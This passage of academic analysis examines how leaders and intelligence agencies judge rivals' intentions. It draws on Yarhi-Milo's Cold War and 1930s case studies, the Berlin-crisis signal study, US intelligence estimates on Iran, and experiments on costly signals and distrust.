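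Reagan also relied on evidence that a hostile Soviet government could easily have provided. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to emigrate, and in late 1987 some of them began to receive exit permits. The permits were few, but they answered a personal request, and Reagan wrote that he was "seeing real deeds from Moscow", although Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. He also wrote that he and Gorbachev had a "chemistry" close to friendship, and he repeatedly cited their private talks as a reason to believe that Gorbachev wanted to reduce tensions. Shultz similarly trusted the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. In September 1987 Shevardnadze told him privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year, and Shultz believed it five months before Gorbachev confirmed the decision in public.

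Yarhi-Milo concludes that Reagan's impressions gave him a context for understanding Gorbachev's costly signals. The dates fit that conclusion better than the claim that the meetings alone persuaded him. They don't show whether Reagan would have believed the same signals from someone he had never met.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first secretary of defense, is the closest thing to a comparison. He had much less contact with Soviet leaders, and Gorbachev's actions didn't reassure him at all. In 1990 he acknowledged that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty Reagan wanted, but he denied that the treaty or the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant an end to the Soviet Union's "long-term aggressive designs".

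Lack of vivid evidence is only one possible explanation for Weinberger's view. He was also the most hawkish of the three at the start, and he thought Gorbachev's commitment to communism was the best guide to his intentions, an opinion he repeated in 2002. His expectations, his personal theory and the lack of vivid evidence would all lead to the same view, so we can't tell from his case which of them mattered. There is also less evidence about him, because his private papers were still classified when Yarhi-Milo wrote and she relied on his memoirs and interviews. He had also left office by the time Gorbachev publicly confirmed the withdrawal.

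Some scholars argue that Reagan, who believed that Marxism-Leninism made governments warlike, was responding to a change in Soviet ideology. Yarhi-Milo answers that ideology and political institutions changed together in those years, and that American officials almost always discussed ideology in connection with its visible effects on institutions. She cites the political scientist Mark Haas, who found that most American leaders doubted Gorbachev's liberalism, despite his greater tolerance, until he proposed major democratic reforms. Haas's finding gives some support to the costly signals explanation, because new institutions would have constrained Gorbachev in a way that a more tolerant policy did not.

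### The British and Hitler

Germany left the League of Nations and the international disarmament talks in 1933. Most British leaders concluded that it wanted limited territorial changes in central and eastern Europe and the return of some colonies. They accepted Adolf Hitler's assurances that he had no ambitions in the west apart from the Rhineland.

Sir Robert Vansittart, the most senior official in the Foreign Office, was more alarmed. By the middle of 1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in eastern Europe soon. He cited Germany's past actions and the militarization of German society, but also Hitler's writings and the daily German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. In April he told his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves".

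The theory of costly signals treats relying on talk as a mistake because talk requires little sacrifice, but this objection applies mainly to assurances. A government that wants foreigners to think it peaceful has no reason to fill its own schools and airwaves with militant rhetoric. Vansittart's evidence was therefore closer to what Jervis called an index than to an ordinary assurance, even though Germany sacrificed little by using such rhetoric.

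In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarized. Vansittart and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, took this as a credible sign that Germany meant to revise the status quo and would not respect its treaties. Neville Chamberlain and other members of the Cabinet still believed Germany's aims were limited. Germany's annexation of Austria two years later did not change the views of Chamberlain, by then prime minister, or Lord Halifax, by then foreign secretary.

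Chamberlain explained all of these actions with the theory that Hitler wanted to bring all Germans, and only Germans, into the Reich. In March 1938 he said that seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would be inconsistent with that policy. His ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, had a different test. Henderson wrote in July 1937 that he would be disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany went back on the 1935 agreement that regulated the size of its navy. He had chosen his index in advance, which is good practice, but nothing Germany did on land could affect it.

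Chamberlain met Hitler during the September 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that he had seen "hardness & ruthlessness" in Hitler's face, yet thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told ministers that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. Several of them doubted this because Hitler had broken so many promises. Halifax changed his mind, and on September 25 he told the Cabinet that Hitler was dictating terms as if he had won a war. Chamberlain called Halifax's change of view "a horrible blow".

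Halifax had once trusted his own impressions as well. After a three-hour meeting with Hitler in November 1937, he reported that the Germans had "no policy of immediate adventure". Within a year he came to distrust Hitler, so a reassuring meeting didn't permanently settle a leader's opinion.

That winter, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was seriously considering an attack on the west. Halifax could not ignore the reports, and most of the Cabinet began to doubt that Hitler's plans were limited. Chamberlain questioned the reports and relied on Henderson, who assured him that Hitler was not planning any adventures. As late as March 9, 1939, Henderson thought Hitler as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia within a week.

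Chamberlain now wrote that it was impossible to deal with Hitler, who had thrown all his assurances "to the wind". Yarhi-Milo stresses that the invasion humiliated Chamberlain by breaking a promise Hitler had made to him personally. This is probably true, but the invasion also contradicted Chamberlain's theory of a year earlier that Hitler wanted only to unite Germans. Halifax gave that reason when he said that Germany had for the first time used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans. Someone with no personal involvement would have had to change his mind too, since the invasion was very unlikely if the theory was true.

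Chamberlain's behavior in the previous six months is better evidence for vividness. He had Hitler's record of broken promises, and later a series of intelligence reports, but he preferred his own impressions and his ambassador's. Germany's rearmament led British leaders to ask what Hitler wanted and limited how they could respond. They rarely used it as their main evidence of his intentions, even though this should have been the easiest case for the capabilities thesis.

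### What changed leaders' minds

Yarhi-Milo finds strong support for the subjective credibility hypothesis in all three cases. For leaders, she rates support for the behavior thesis as moderate in the two Cold War cases and support for the capabilities thesis as weak in all three. She says her results do not refute the logic of costly signals.

Brzezinski revised his assessment over the Horn of Africa, Carter over Afghanistan, Chamberlain over Czechoslovakia, and Reagan and Shultz over the missile treaty, the withdrawal and the reforms. Under the behavior thesis, nearly all of these actions would count as costly. Yarhi-Milo does not describe any of the five leaders as moving from one category to another because of a personal impression alone.

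Impressions also helped keep Chamberlain's opinion unchanged and made costly actions more persuasive to Carter and Reagan. The invasion contradicted what Carter thought he had learned about Brezhnev, while the withdrawal agreed with what Reagan thought he had learned about Gorbachev. Leaders responded to some costly actions and dismissed others, so they did not simply prefer vivid evidence to costly signals. Colleagues with much the same information disagreed about which actions counted.

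Yarhi-Milo's second test depends on leaders' stated reasons, which aren't always their real ones. Carter explained his change of mind in a television interview, and Reagan praised Gorbachev in public while negotiating with him. Chamberlain's letters to his sisters are better evidence, because he didn't write them to persuade the public. Leaders' positions might also have shaped their reasons, since a defense secretary has an interest in a hostile Soviet Union and a secretary of state has an interest in diplomacy. Yarhi-Milo considered this and found no support for it. Weinberger and Vance both defended their assessments long after they left office, and the British Foreign Office was more alarmed about Germany than the military chiefs were.

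Relying on impressions is not obviously a bias. Someone who spends hours with a rival learns things that no report contains, such as how he reacts to an unexpected question. Jack Matlock, Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, remarked that people who reach the top of one political system understand how leaders make decisions in another. Yarhi-Milo calls the method rational "in some sense" but extremely risky, and in her *Q&A* interview with Debenedetti (2016) about the book, she called the method "highly biased".

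Her study can't settle the matter because she didn't test which observers were right. That would require establishing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders believed they intended. Hindsight suggests that personal impressions can help or mislead. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler misled him badly. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev seems to have served him better than his intelligence agencies' view that Gorbachev's cooperative posture was a ploy.

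Hall and Yarhi-Milo had already made a narrower argument about sincerity in 2012. Their main cases were again Chamberlain and Reagan, so their article is not independent confirmation, and they present it as a test of whether the idea is plausible. They also briefly discuss President Kennedy's 1961 meeting in Vienna with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, which shows that a meeting can worsen a leader's opinion of his rival's sincerity.

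All three of Yarhi-Milo's cases involve Western democracies judging non-democratic governments. She explains that non-democracies have not released enough material for a similar study of their leaders. Nobody can tell from this evidence whether Brezhnev or Hitler relied on impressions in the same way, or whether democratic leaders do so when they judge other democracies.

Her focus on personal meetings is the most important limit when applying her findings to secret sites. Carter in 1980 and Chamberlain in 1939 reacted strongly partly because each felt that another leader had deceived him personally. Discovering a site that nobody had ever denied would not involve that kind of deception. If the other leader had denied the site face to face, discovering it might be closer to what Carter and Chamberlain experienced, but the archival cases don't test this.

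### Counting signals in the Berlin crisis

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) studied how much different kinds of signal affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. The Soviet Union repeatedly threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. A historian who quotes a few dozen documents might unintentionally choose the ones that fit an argument. Katagiri and Min reduced that risk by using a computer to classify more than 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis.

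For private statements, the researchers used nearly 4,000 State Department documents, mainly cables from American diplomats in Germany and Moscow. For public statements, they used about 10,700 translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases. Another 3,700 documents recorded what people in the White House thought. The researchers divided the texts into 300-word segments, read 500 to 800 from each collection, and marked those that expressed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They then trained a statistical model to classify the rest in the same way. For actions, they searched *New York Times* reports and found 91 hostile events, including the construction of the Berlin Wall and the shooting down of a plane.

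Katagiri and Min used weekly counts to estimate how much White House concern rose when a signal of a given kind occurred. Actions had the largest effect. In their April 2018 draft, one additional hostile action was associated with an immediate increase of about 4.5 to 6.3 percent in White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve, and a long-run increase of 11.6 to 16.5 percent. For one additional private threat from a high-ranking Soviet official, the increases were 2.1 to 3.3 percent and 5.4 to 8.4 percent. Public statements had no clear effect.

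The ranking does not fit the usual theory of costly signals. Under that theory, public threats should be at least as credible as actions, because they make it harder for a leader to back down, and private threats should be the least credible. Katagiri and Min attribute the difference to noise. Officials have limited attention, and only 13 of 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and November 1963 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. A public statement competes with thousands of others, many of them meant for different audiences, whereas a private message has one recipient and usually one purpose. Katagiri and Min found that public statements did vary more in how much resolve they expressed.

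They give a later example of a public signal that was misread. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show its resolve to the Soviet Union. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The strong effect of actions could reflect either their cost or their vividness, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Yarhi-Milo. Katagiri and Min expected actions to matter partly because they are rare and conspicuous, and they cite her book in support. In 81 of their 91 events, the other side stopped or detained military convoys and transports. Holding up a few trucks at a checkpoint costs little, apart from the risk of escalation. The draft's abstract refers to "costly actions" and the published article's abstract to "material actions", which describes the events more accurately.

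The private statements in the study are also a poor substitute for the meetings that Yarhi-Milo emphasizes. Most reached Washington as written cables, so their readers had not seen the speaker's face or heard his tone. Private statements had more effect than public ones, which fits her finding that leaders take private assurances seriously but is weak evidence about personal impressions.

A state's resolve in a crisis is different from its long-term intentions. A president might learn from a stopped convoy that the Soviets were willing to fight over Berlin and still not know whether they wanted anything beyond Berlin.

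## What do intelligence agencies rely on instead?

The other half of the selective attention thesis, which Yarhi-Milo calls the organizational expertise hypothesis, concerns the agencies that advise leaders. Intelligence agencies devote most of their effort to a rival's weapons, because they can count and track them. Governments also ask these agencies what the rival plans to do, but nobody has a straightforward way to find out. Analysts therefore tend to infer the rival's plans from what they know about its weapons.

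Armed forces are relatively easy to watch. Yarhi-Milo cites the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who notes that troops live in identifiable garrisons, must train periodically, and usually deploy in numbers too large to hide. An analyst can follow them for years and present the results in tables that look scientific. George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, recalled that from the mid-1960s until the Soviet collapse the Americans knew roughly how many warheads and combat aircraft the Soviets had, and where, but not why they needed so many.

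The capabilities thesis also predicts that agencies will judge a rival by its military strength, because it treats strength as the best evidence of intentions. If that were the reason, leaders would rely on it too. Yarhi-Milo thinks agencies do so out of a habit that comes from specializing in counting, which leaders need not share. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing agencies with leaders, and in her three cases leaders rarely cited weapons as their main evidence.

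### The American estimates

For the Cold War cases, Yarhi-Milo read the sections on intentions in the National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative assessments that American agencies produce together. In the late 1970s, the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic, while the military agencies thought it was expansionist. But they all based their judgments on Soviet strength. Agencies that believed the Soviets were confident in their power expected more aggression, and those that rated Soviet forces lower expected more moderate aims.

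NIE 11-4-78, an estimate from 1978, illustrates this argument. Its drafters expected assertive Soviet behavior to continue for as long as Soviet leaders believed that they were gaining strength and the West was losing it. They thought Brezhnev's successors might use force more assertively "in pursuit of their global ambitions" if they saw the balance as favorable and were less impressed by American power than he had been. The drafters also mentioned Soviet conduct over arms control and détente, but such references were rare in the estimates.

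In the 1978 estimate, analysts took the Soviets' global ambitions for granted and used the military balance to predict when the Soviets would act on them, which isn't quite the same as inferring intentions from weapons. An opportunistic state would behave as they predicted, since it holds back until it expects to lose less by acting. The estimate is therefore good evidence that analysts thought mainly about military strength, but weaker evidence that they inferred Soviet intentions from it.

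During Reagan's second term, the agencies concluded that Gorbachev was making concessions and seeking better relations because the Soviet economy was declining relative to the West's and the military balance would soon shift against him. In a late-1987 estimate, analysts wrote that his long-term plan was to restrain defense spending so that a stronger economy could meet military needs later, use diplomacy to limit the American buildup, and exploit his country's improved image to gain influence abroad. The Defense Intelligence Agency dissented, but only because it doubted that he could reduce overall defense spending in the period.

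The agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz changed theirs. Even in an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they described the intentions of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact as hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

The agencies' habit of counting missiles is only one explanation for this delay. They attributed Gorbachev's concessions to deception and economic trouble, as a distrustful leader would, and might have done so even if they had put less effort into counting.

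### The British Chiefs of Staff

The British evidence is more limited. The Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff, whose papers combined the work of the three armed services' intelligence branches, seldom discussed what Germany wanted. When they did, they based their judgments on German rearmament. In 1934 they thought that Germany wanted to change the order in eastern Europe but would not risk war with Britain while Germany was the weaker power. In 1936 they concluded that Germany was seeking military superiority and judged its intentions to be more hostile.

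British intelligence kept changing its estimate of when Germany would be ready for war. Late in 1937 it thought the German General Staff was unlikely to consider its army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40. In April 1938 it estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, when German forces would be at their most efficient. Germany invaded Poland on September 1, 1939. The attaché was almost exactly right and the April estimate was more than two years too late, although both were based on German military readiness.

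A military staff has to estimate when an enemy will be able to fight, whatever it believes about the enemy's plans. The Chiefs may therefore have focused on numbers as much because of this task as because of any theory about intentions. Yarhi-Milo accepts that this case doesn't allow definite conclusions, because the Chiefs and the Foreign Office divided the work between them.

### Circular estimates

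Yarhi-Milo found that the drafters of American estimates did not always notice when their reasoning was circular. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

Such assumptions matter most in projections. A satellite can photograph existing missile silos, but the size of a force in five years depends on how many missiles the rival chooses to build. Suppose a rival has 100 missiles and factories that can make between 20 and 60 a year. An analyst who assumes the rival wants superiority will use the higher rate and project 400 missiles in five years, while one who assumes it only wants to keep up will use the lower rate and project 200.

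Suppose an official who puts the chance of hostility at 30 percent reads the projection of 400. He thinks a force that large is twice as likely if the rival is hostile, so he doubles the odds and arrives at 46 percent. If next year's projection rests on the same assumption and he doubles the odds again, he reaches 63 percent, although nobody has seen a new missile. He should have left the odds unchanged both times, because the analyst would have projected 400 whatever the rival was planning.

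American agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defense spending in the 1980s, and Yarhi-Milo thinks this contributed to their exaggerated view of Soviet hostility. By 1986 the CIA's own Soviet specialists worried that the projections were too high. She doesn't establish how much of the error came from assuming hostile aims and how much from ordinary mistakes. Later observation can test an assumption of hostile aims, since an analyst who relied on it to project 60 missiles a year and then counts 20 has a reason to question it.

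### Why leaders set the estimates aside

Neither Carter's advisers nor Reagan's used the National Intelligence Estimates to decide what the Soviets intended. Brzezinski complained that intelligence on the Soviet Union was weak on "politology" and gave the president little help in working out Soviet aims. Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, and later wrote that he had little confidence in the intelligence reports. British ministers relied more on reports from the Secret Intelligence Service's human sources than on the Chiefs' strategic papers.

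Some intelligence officials also doubted that they knew better than the leaders they advised. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said in a 1997 interview that he always had to remember that the president might have "met with Brezhnev last week". Turner had never met Brezhnev, so if he and Carter disagreed about what Brezhnev would do next, he had to allow that Carter might understand the man better.

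Turner's modesty was reasonable, but it weakened an independent check on the president's judgment. Carter had met Brezhnev at only one summit, and the impression he formed there proved unreliable. Vansittart claimed the same kind of insight when he said he knew the Germans better than the armed services did. Vansittart looks right in hindsight, but Chamberlain was just as confident in his reading of Hitler, so confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

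### Are analysts less susceptible to vivid evidence?

Intelligence agencies are best at finding and measuring facilities. A president may think he understands a foreign leader better than the CIA does, but he has no independent knowledge of a building in a remote valley. If the organizational expertise hypothesis is right, analysts will treat a secret site as evidence of capability and ask how large it is, how much power it uses and what it can produce. The president may react more to the photograph of the site, or to his counterpart's earlier denial that it existed.

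A president and the intelligence agencies could react differently to the same discovery. A small workshop whose existence a rival's leader had denied in person might alarm the president but barely change the agencies' assessment. The agencies might also worry about the expansion of a known factory that didn't concern the president. Both predictions extend Yarhi-Milo's hypotheses beyond her evidence.

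The closest thing to such a discovery in her cases is the Soviet brigade in Cuba. The panic in Washington in 1979 subsided only when American officials realized that the brigade had been there since 1962. They had corrected a count of Soviet forces that had been wrong for 17 years. An agency that judges intentions by changes in its counts has to distinguish a rival's buildup from an improvement in its own knowledge. A newly found site raises the same problem, because the rival may have built it long before it was found.

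Analysts may be susceptible to vividness too. Richards Heuer thought they were, and he wrote about the problem for colleagues at the CIA between 1978 and 1986. He collected those articles, which he based on published research in cognitive psychology, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). In the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, he applies the findings on vividness to intelligence work.

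Heuer's main example is smoking among American doctors, all of whom knew the statistics that linked cigarettes to cancer. Twenty years after the Surgeon General's report, radiologists who examined lung x-rays every day had the lowest rate of smoking, and doctors were more likely to smoke the further their specialty was from the lungs. Heuer concludes that experience influenced them more than data did. But doctors choose their specialties, and smokers may have avoided those that dealt with lungs. If Heuer is right, though, people who interpret satellite photographs could be swayed by them in the same way, since radiologists also work from images and their expertise didn't make those images less persuasive.

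Heuer infers from such findings only that it "seems likely" that intelligence analysts give statistics too little weight. He reports no experiment that tested how vividness affects analysts. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) similarly describes his book as an attempt to interpret general psychological findings for the analyst's work.

Heuer gives a reason why analysts may encounter less vivid evidence than leaders do. They mostly read what other people have seen or heard, and many have spent less time in the country they study than academics or other officials have. When they do visit it or talk to someone from there, the experience is memorable and can mislead them. Turner never met Brezhnev, so we can't tell whether a meeting would have affected him as it did Carter. Several agencies jointly produced the estimates that Yarhi-Milo read, and drafting by committee may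 remove impressions that individual analysts find persuasive.

Another bias that Heuer describes may matter more for secret sites. Researchers showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked them to divide 100 failures among its branches. Other mechanics saw a version with three of the seven branches missing, and they raised "other problems" by only half as much as they needed to cover the missing cases. Analysts with a long list of known facilities may also allow too little for those they haven't found. A discovery would then surprise them more than it should, even if they saw it only as a line in a table.

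### Iran: a large stockpile and no decision

In the recent dispute over Iran, American intelligence agencies did not infer the country's intentions from the size of its uranium stockpile. Iran had enriched large amounts of uranium, which can fuel reactors or, at high purity, bombs. It also had a record of concealing nuclear work, including the Fordow enrichment plant, which was exposed in 2009. On March 25, 2025, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the agencies' joint assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, Gabbard (2025) described the stockpile as unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. But she also testified that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003.

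The agencies assessed the size of Iran's stockpile separately from whether Iran planned to build a bomb, although the organizational expertise hypothesis suggests they would treat the record stockpile as evidence of such a plan. Gabbard's evidence of political change was that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons in public, which she thought had probably emboldened supporters of the weapons within the government. The agencies may have had less need to rely on counts because they had unusually good sources on Iranian decisions, but her testimony did not reveal their sources.

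On June 17, with Israel and Iran at war, President Trump told reporters that Iran was "very close" to having a weapon. PBS's *America's spies say Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon* (2025) and Axios' *Trump dismisses Gabbard's testimony on Iran nukes* (2025) both report that he said of Gabbard's testimony, "I don't care what she said." PolitiFact quotes another exchange, in which a reporter told him that his agencies had no evidence that Iran was building a weapon. Trump replied that the agencies were wrong, and then said that Gabbard was wrong.

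Gabbard maintained that she and Trump were saying "the same thing", according to the FactCheck.org article *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*. An expert PolitiFact consulted thought both claims could be true, since Iran could make fuel for a weapon within weeks if it chose to, but might not have chosen to. That reconciles Trump's "very close" with her testimony, but not his statement that the agencies were wrong. His replies are evidence that a president may overrule his agencies in public, but they don't reveal what had persuaded him, so they aren't evidence that it was something vivid.

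The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and on February 28, 2026, it and Israel began a new war. Trump told congressional leaders in March that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Hall and Schneid (2026), in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*, report that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had said the day before that the agency had "no evidence" of Iran building a bomb. In written testimony to the Senate on March 18, Gabbard said Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. She skipped that passage when she read her statement aloud, and told a senator that time had been running long.

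The next day, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told the House that before the new war Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure and still intended to rebuild enrichment. A state can intend to rebuild without having started, so this may be compatible with her earlier statement that Iran had made no effort to rebuild, although "trying to recover" fits awkwardly with it. Neither statement supports the claim that a weapon was two weeks away. When a senator asked whether the agencies had found an imminent nuclear threat, Gabbard answered that only the president could determine that. She was denying that the judgment was the agencies' to make, unlike Turner, who had deferred to a president who might know more.

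Ali Khamenei died on the first day of the 2026 war, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. American agencies believe that the son is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports a stronger assessment, that he is seeking a warhead for a long-range missile. Both are press accounts of assessments that the agencies have not published. Because the assessments concern Mojtaba after two wars, they can't show that the agencies were wrong about his father in 2025.

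The agencies still use the older style of reasoning. In September 2026, Ynet's *US intelligence* relayed another New York Times report, in which officials described Iran as more confident in its ability to inflict damage and possibly preparing to escalate. In the 1978 estimate, analysts had similarly expected Soviet leaders to become more assertive as they grew more confident in their strength.

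## Do costly signals and vivid evidence change minds in experiments?

Carter may have reacted to the invasion of Afghanistan as he did because it was costly to the Soviet Union, because it was vivid, or because he was already worried. Historians cannot rerun 1979 with one of these factors removed, but experimenters can do something similar. They randomly assign people to two groups, describe a rival to both, and mention a costly signal to only one. A clear difference between the groups' average answers is therefore probably due to the signal. These experiments are less realistic than actual crises, however, because the rival is often imaginary and participants know that nobody will go to war over their answers.

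### Threats and estimates of resolve

Most participants in such experiments have never governed, but Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, as well as on ordinary citizens. They tested both mechanisms that Fearon distinguished, sinking costs and tying hands. Each changed how resolved a state seemed to both leaders and the public. Critics had doubted that leaders understand costly signals the way the models assume, and this is some of the most direct evidence that they do.

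But the leaders varied considerably in how credible they found the signals. The difference depended on their foreign policy dispositions, not on their military or political experience. This fits the archives, where Brzezinski and Vance served in the same administration and drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet operations.

Like the study of the Berlin crisis, the Knesset experiment was about resolve, so it tells us little about how leaders judge long-term intentions.

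Observers also consider signals alongside other evidence about a state. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) ran a conjoint experiment on ordinary Americans. Respondents judged profiles of states whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate each feature's separate effect. They relied heavily on a state's capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its signals and its past actions. They also judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies, which counts against the theory that democratic leaders make more credible threats because voters can punish them for backing down. In a related study, a group of elite decision-makers also judged democracies to be less resolved, and interpreted costly signals much as the public did.

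The Americans used capabilities, but leaders in the archival cases rarely cited weapons as their main evidence of intentions. The survey question may explain part of the difference, since a strong state can more easily stand firm whatever it wants. The experiment's format may explain more. Respondents in a conjoint experiment see a state's military strength alongside its other features and can hardly overlook it, whereas Brzezinski could leave the National Intelligence Estimates unread.

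### Reassurance and distrust

To reassure people, a peaceful signal has to overcome their existing fear of the adversary. Kertzer and colleagues studied this problem in two survey experiments on the American public, using the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the agreement, Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The people who needed reassurance least changed their beliefs most, so the signals widened disagreement among Americans.

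A government trying to reassure a rival might therefore find that the same concession wins over one administration and achieves little with the next. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender needs to know something about the recipient's general outlook. The sender may also have chosen the concession because it is a costly signal, without considering how a hawk would explain it.

The widening gap is consistent with motivated skepticism, in which distrust makes a concession seem less informative, but it doesn't prove it, because the same evidence moves a percentage less when someone starts near certainty. Suppose a dove puts the chance of hostility at 50 percent and a hawk puts it at 95, and both think a hostile adversary is one-fifth as likely as a peaceful one to accept an inspection. If the adversary accepts, the dove's estimate falls to 17 percent and the hawk's to 79. The dove has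 moved 33 points and the hawk only 16, and the gap between them has grown from 45 points to 62, although neither has discounted the evidence. If the hawk had started at 70 percent, he would have fallen to 32, a drop of 38 points. A fair comparison therefore uses odds, which both people in this example divide by five.

People may also respond differently to good and bad news. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of the American public and found that respondents took aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but doubted conciliatory gestures. They found it credible as aggression when another state mobilized a small proportion of its army, but did not see removing even a large proportion as conciliatory.

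Kim calls this a negativity bias. Yarhi-Milo expects the same pattern from leaders who already distrust a rival, and Kim's experiment suggests that it extends to the general public. But some of the asymmetry could be sound reasoning, because the share of an army that moves doesn't measure how informative the move is. A peaceful state seldom has a reason to mobilize even a small force, while a hostile state can withdraw a large one and send it back a month later. Suppose that in a given year 20 percent of hostile states and 5 percent of peaceful ones mobilize a small force, while 30 percent of hostile states and 40 percent of peaceful ones make a large withdrawal. A hostile state would then be four times as likely as a peaceful one to mobilize, but only three-quarters as likely to withdraw. With these invented figures, a careful observer would react to the mobilization and almost ignore the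 withdrawal. To establish a bias, a researcher would need to compare reactions to good and bad news that are equally informative.

The comparison between a secret site and an accepted inspection has the same problem. The site is bad news and the inspection is good news, so a leader who reacts more to the site might have a negativity bias rather than a particular sensitivity to photographs. The site was also the weaker evidence in the earlier worked example, and Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence. Sensitivity to photographs, negativity bias and overreaction to weak evidence would all make the leader react more to the site.

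### What the laboratory game adds

In their laboratory test of Kydd's model, Yoder and Haynes knew which players were peaceful, so they could measure how informative a signal was. They told each player that the chance of a peaceful partner was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After the partner's first move, the player guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and stated their confidence between 50 and 100 percent. The researchers could therefore compare the player's beliefs before and after the signal. They collected 8,046 observations in 18 sessions.

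They distinguish a signal's objective credibility, which depends on how much more often peaceful players send it than hostile ones do, from its subjective credibility, which depends on how much its receivers change their beliefs. Both rose with the stakes. As Kydd predicted, peaceful pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But their highest cooperation rate, averaged over the three levels of initial trust, was only a little over 40 percent.

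Initial distrust reduced cooperation more than Kydd had expected. When players knew that only a third of potential partners were peaceful, two peaceful players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes add that this doesn't refute the logic of the model, in which the range of workable stakes narrows as trust falls. But low trust does make that range harder for real people to find.

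Some of the failures cost the players themselves money. With a two-thirds chance of a peaceful partner and a stakes factor of 0.6, a peaceful player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in the first round and 65 cents by defecting. Across all situations where cooperating paid more, given how others actually played, peaceful players still defected 43.4 percent of the time.

The defectors also learned less from what they saw. After a partner cooperated, their trust rose by about 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 points among players who had cooperated. They then guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators, so their pessimism didn't reflect better insight. Risk aversion could explain why they defected, but not why they read a partner's cooperation less accurately.

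Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition some people have, not something that anarchy among states forces on everyone. The Knesset experiment also suggests this, since disposition mattered there. The game let the researchers judge players' errors against a known standard. Outside the laboratory, people can always defend worst-case thinking with claims that nobody can check, as Weinberger could by calling Gorbachev's concessions a trick.

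One proposed remedy for excessive distrust is to imagine how the situation looks to the other side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a survey experiment in China and the United States. They found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both publics, with more among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed the policies people preferred, but often toward escalation, which may be because the perspective they imagined was hostile. The study adds to archival research that covers only Western governments, although its Chinese evidence comes from the public, not from leaders.

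### Do these results apply to leaders?

Nearly all the players in the laboratory game were undergraduates. Yoder and Haynes cite Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz, who found that students and military officers differed in their choices and in how much information they sought. If policymakers are more rational than students, they might cooperate more often than the players did. That would strengthen the support for Kydd's mechanism and weaken the evidence of excessive pessimism.

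Leaders may differ less from ordinary citizens than political scientists have supposed. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, combined 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave political elites and ordinary citizens the same treatment. He found that scholars overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. He also compared their foreign policy opinions over 43 years and attributed many of the gaps to differences in the groups' basic composition rather than to the elites' expertise.

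This makes it more reasonable to apply results from experiments on the public to leaders, at least when both have the same information. It is less helpful for judging which information would reach a leader or hold his attention.

Leaders also form judgments in groups. Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, ran a large experiment in which some participants assessed an adversary's resolve alone and others in groups. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when they received new information. The researchers suggest that a small group's first impression may matter more than any later signal, costly or not.

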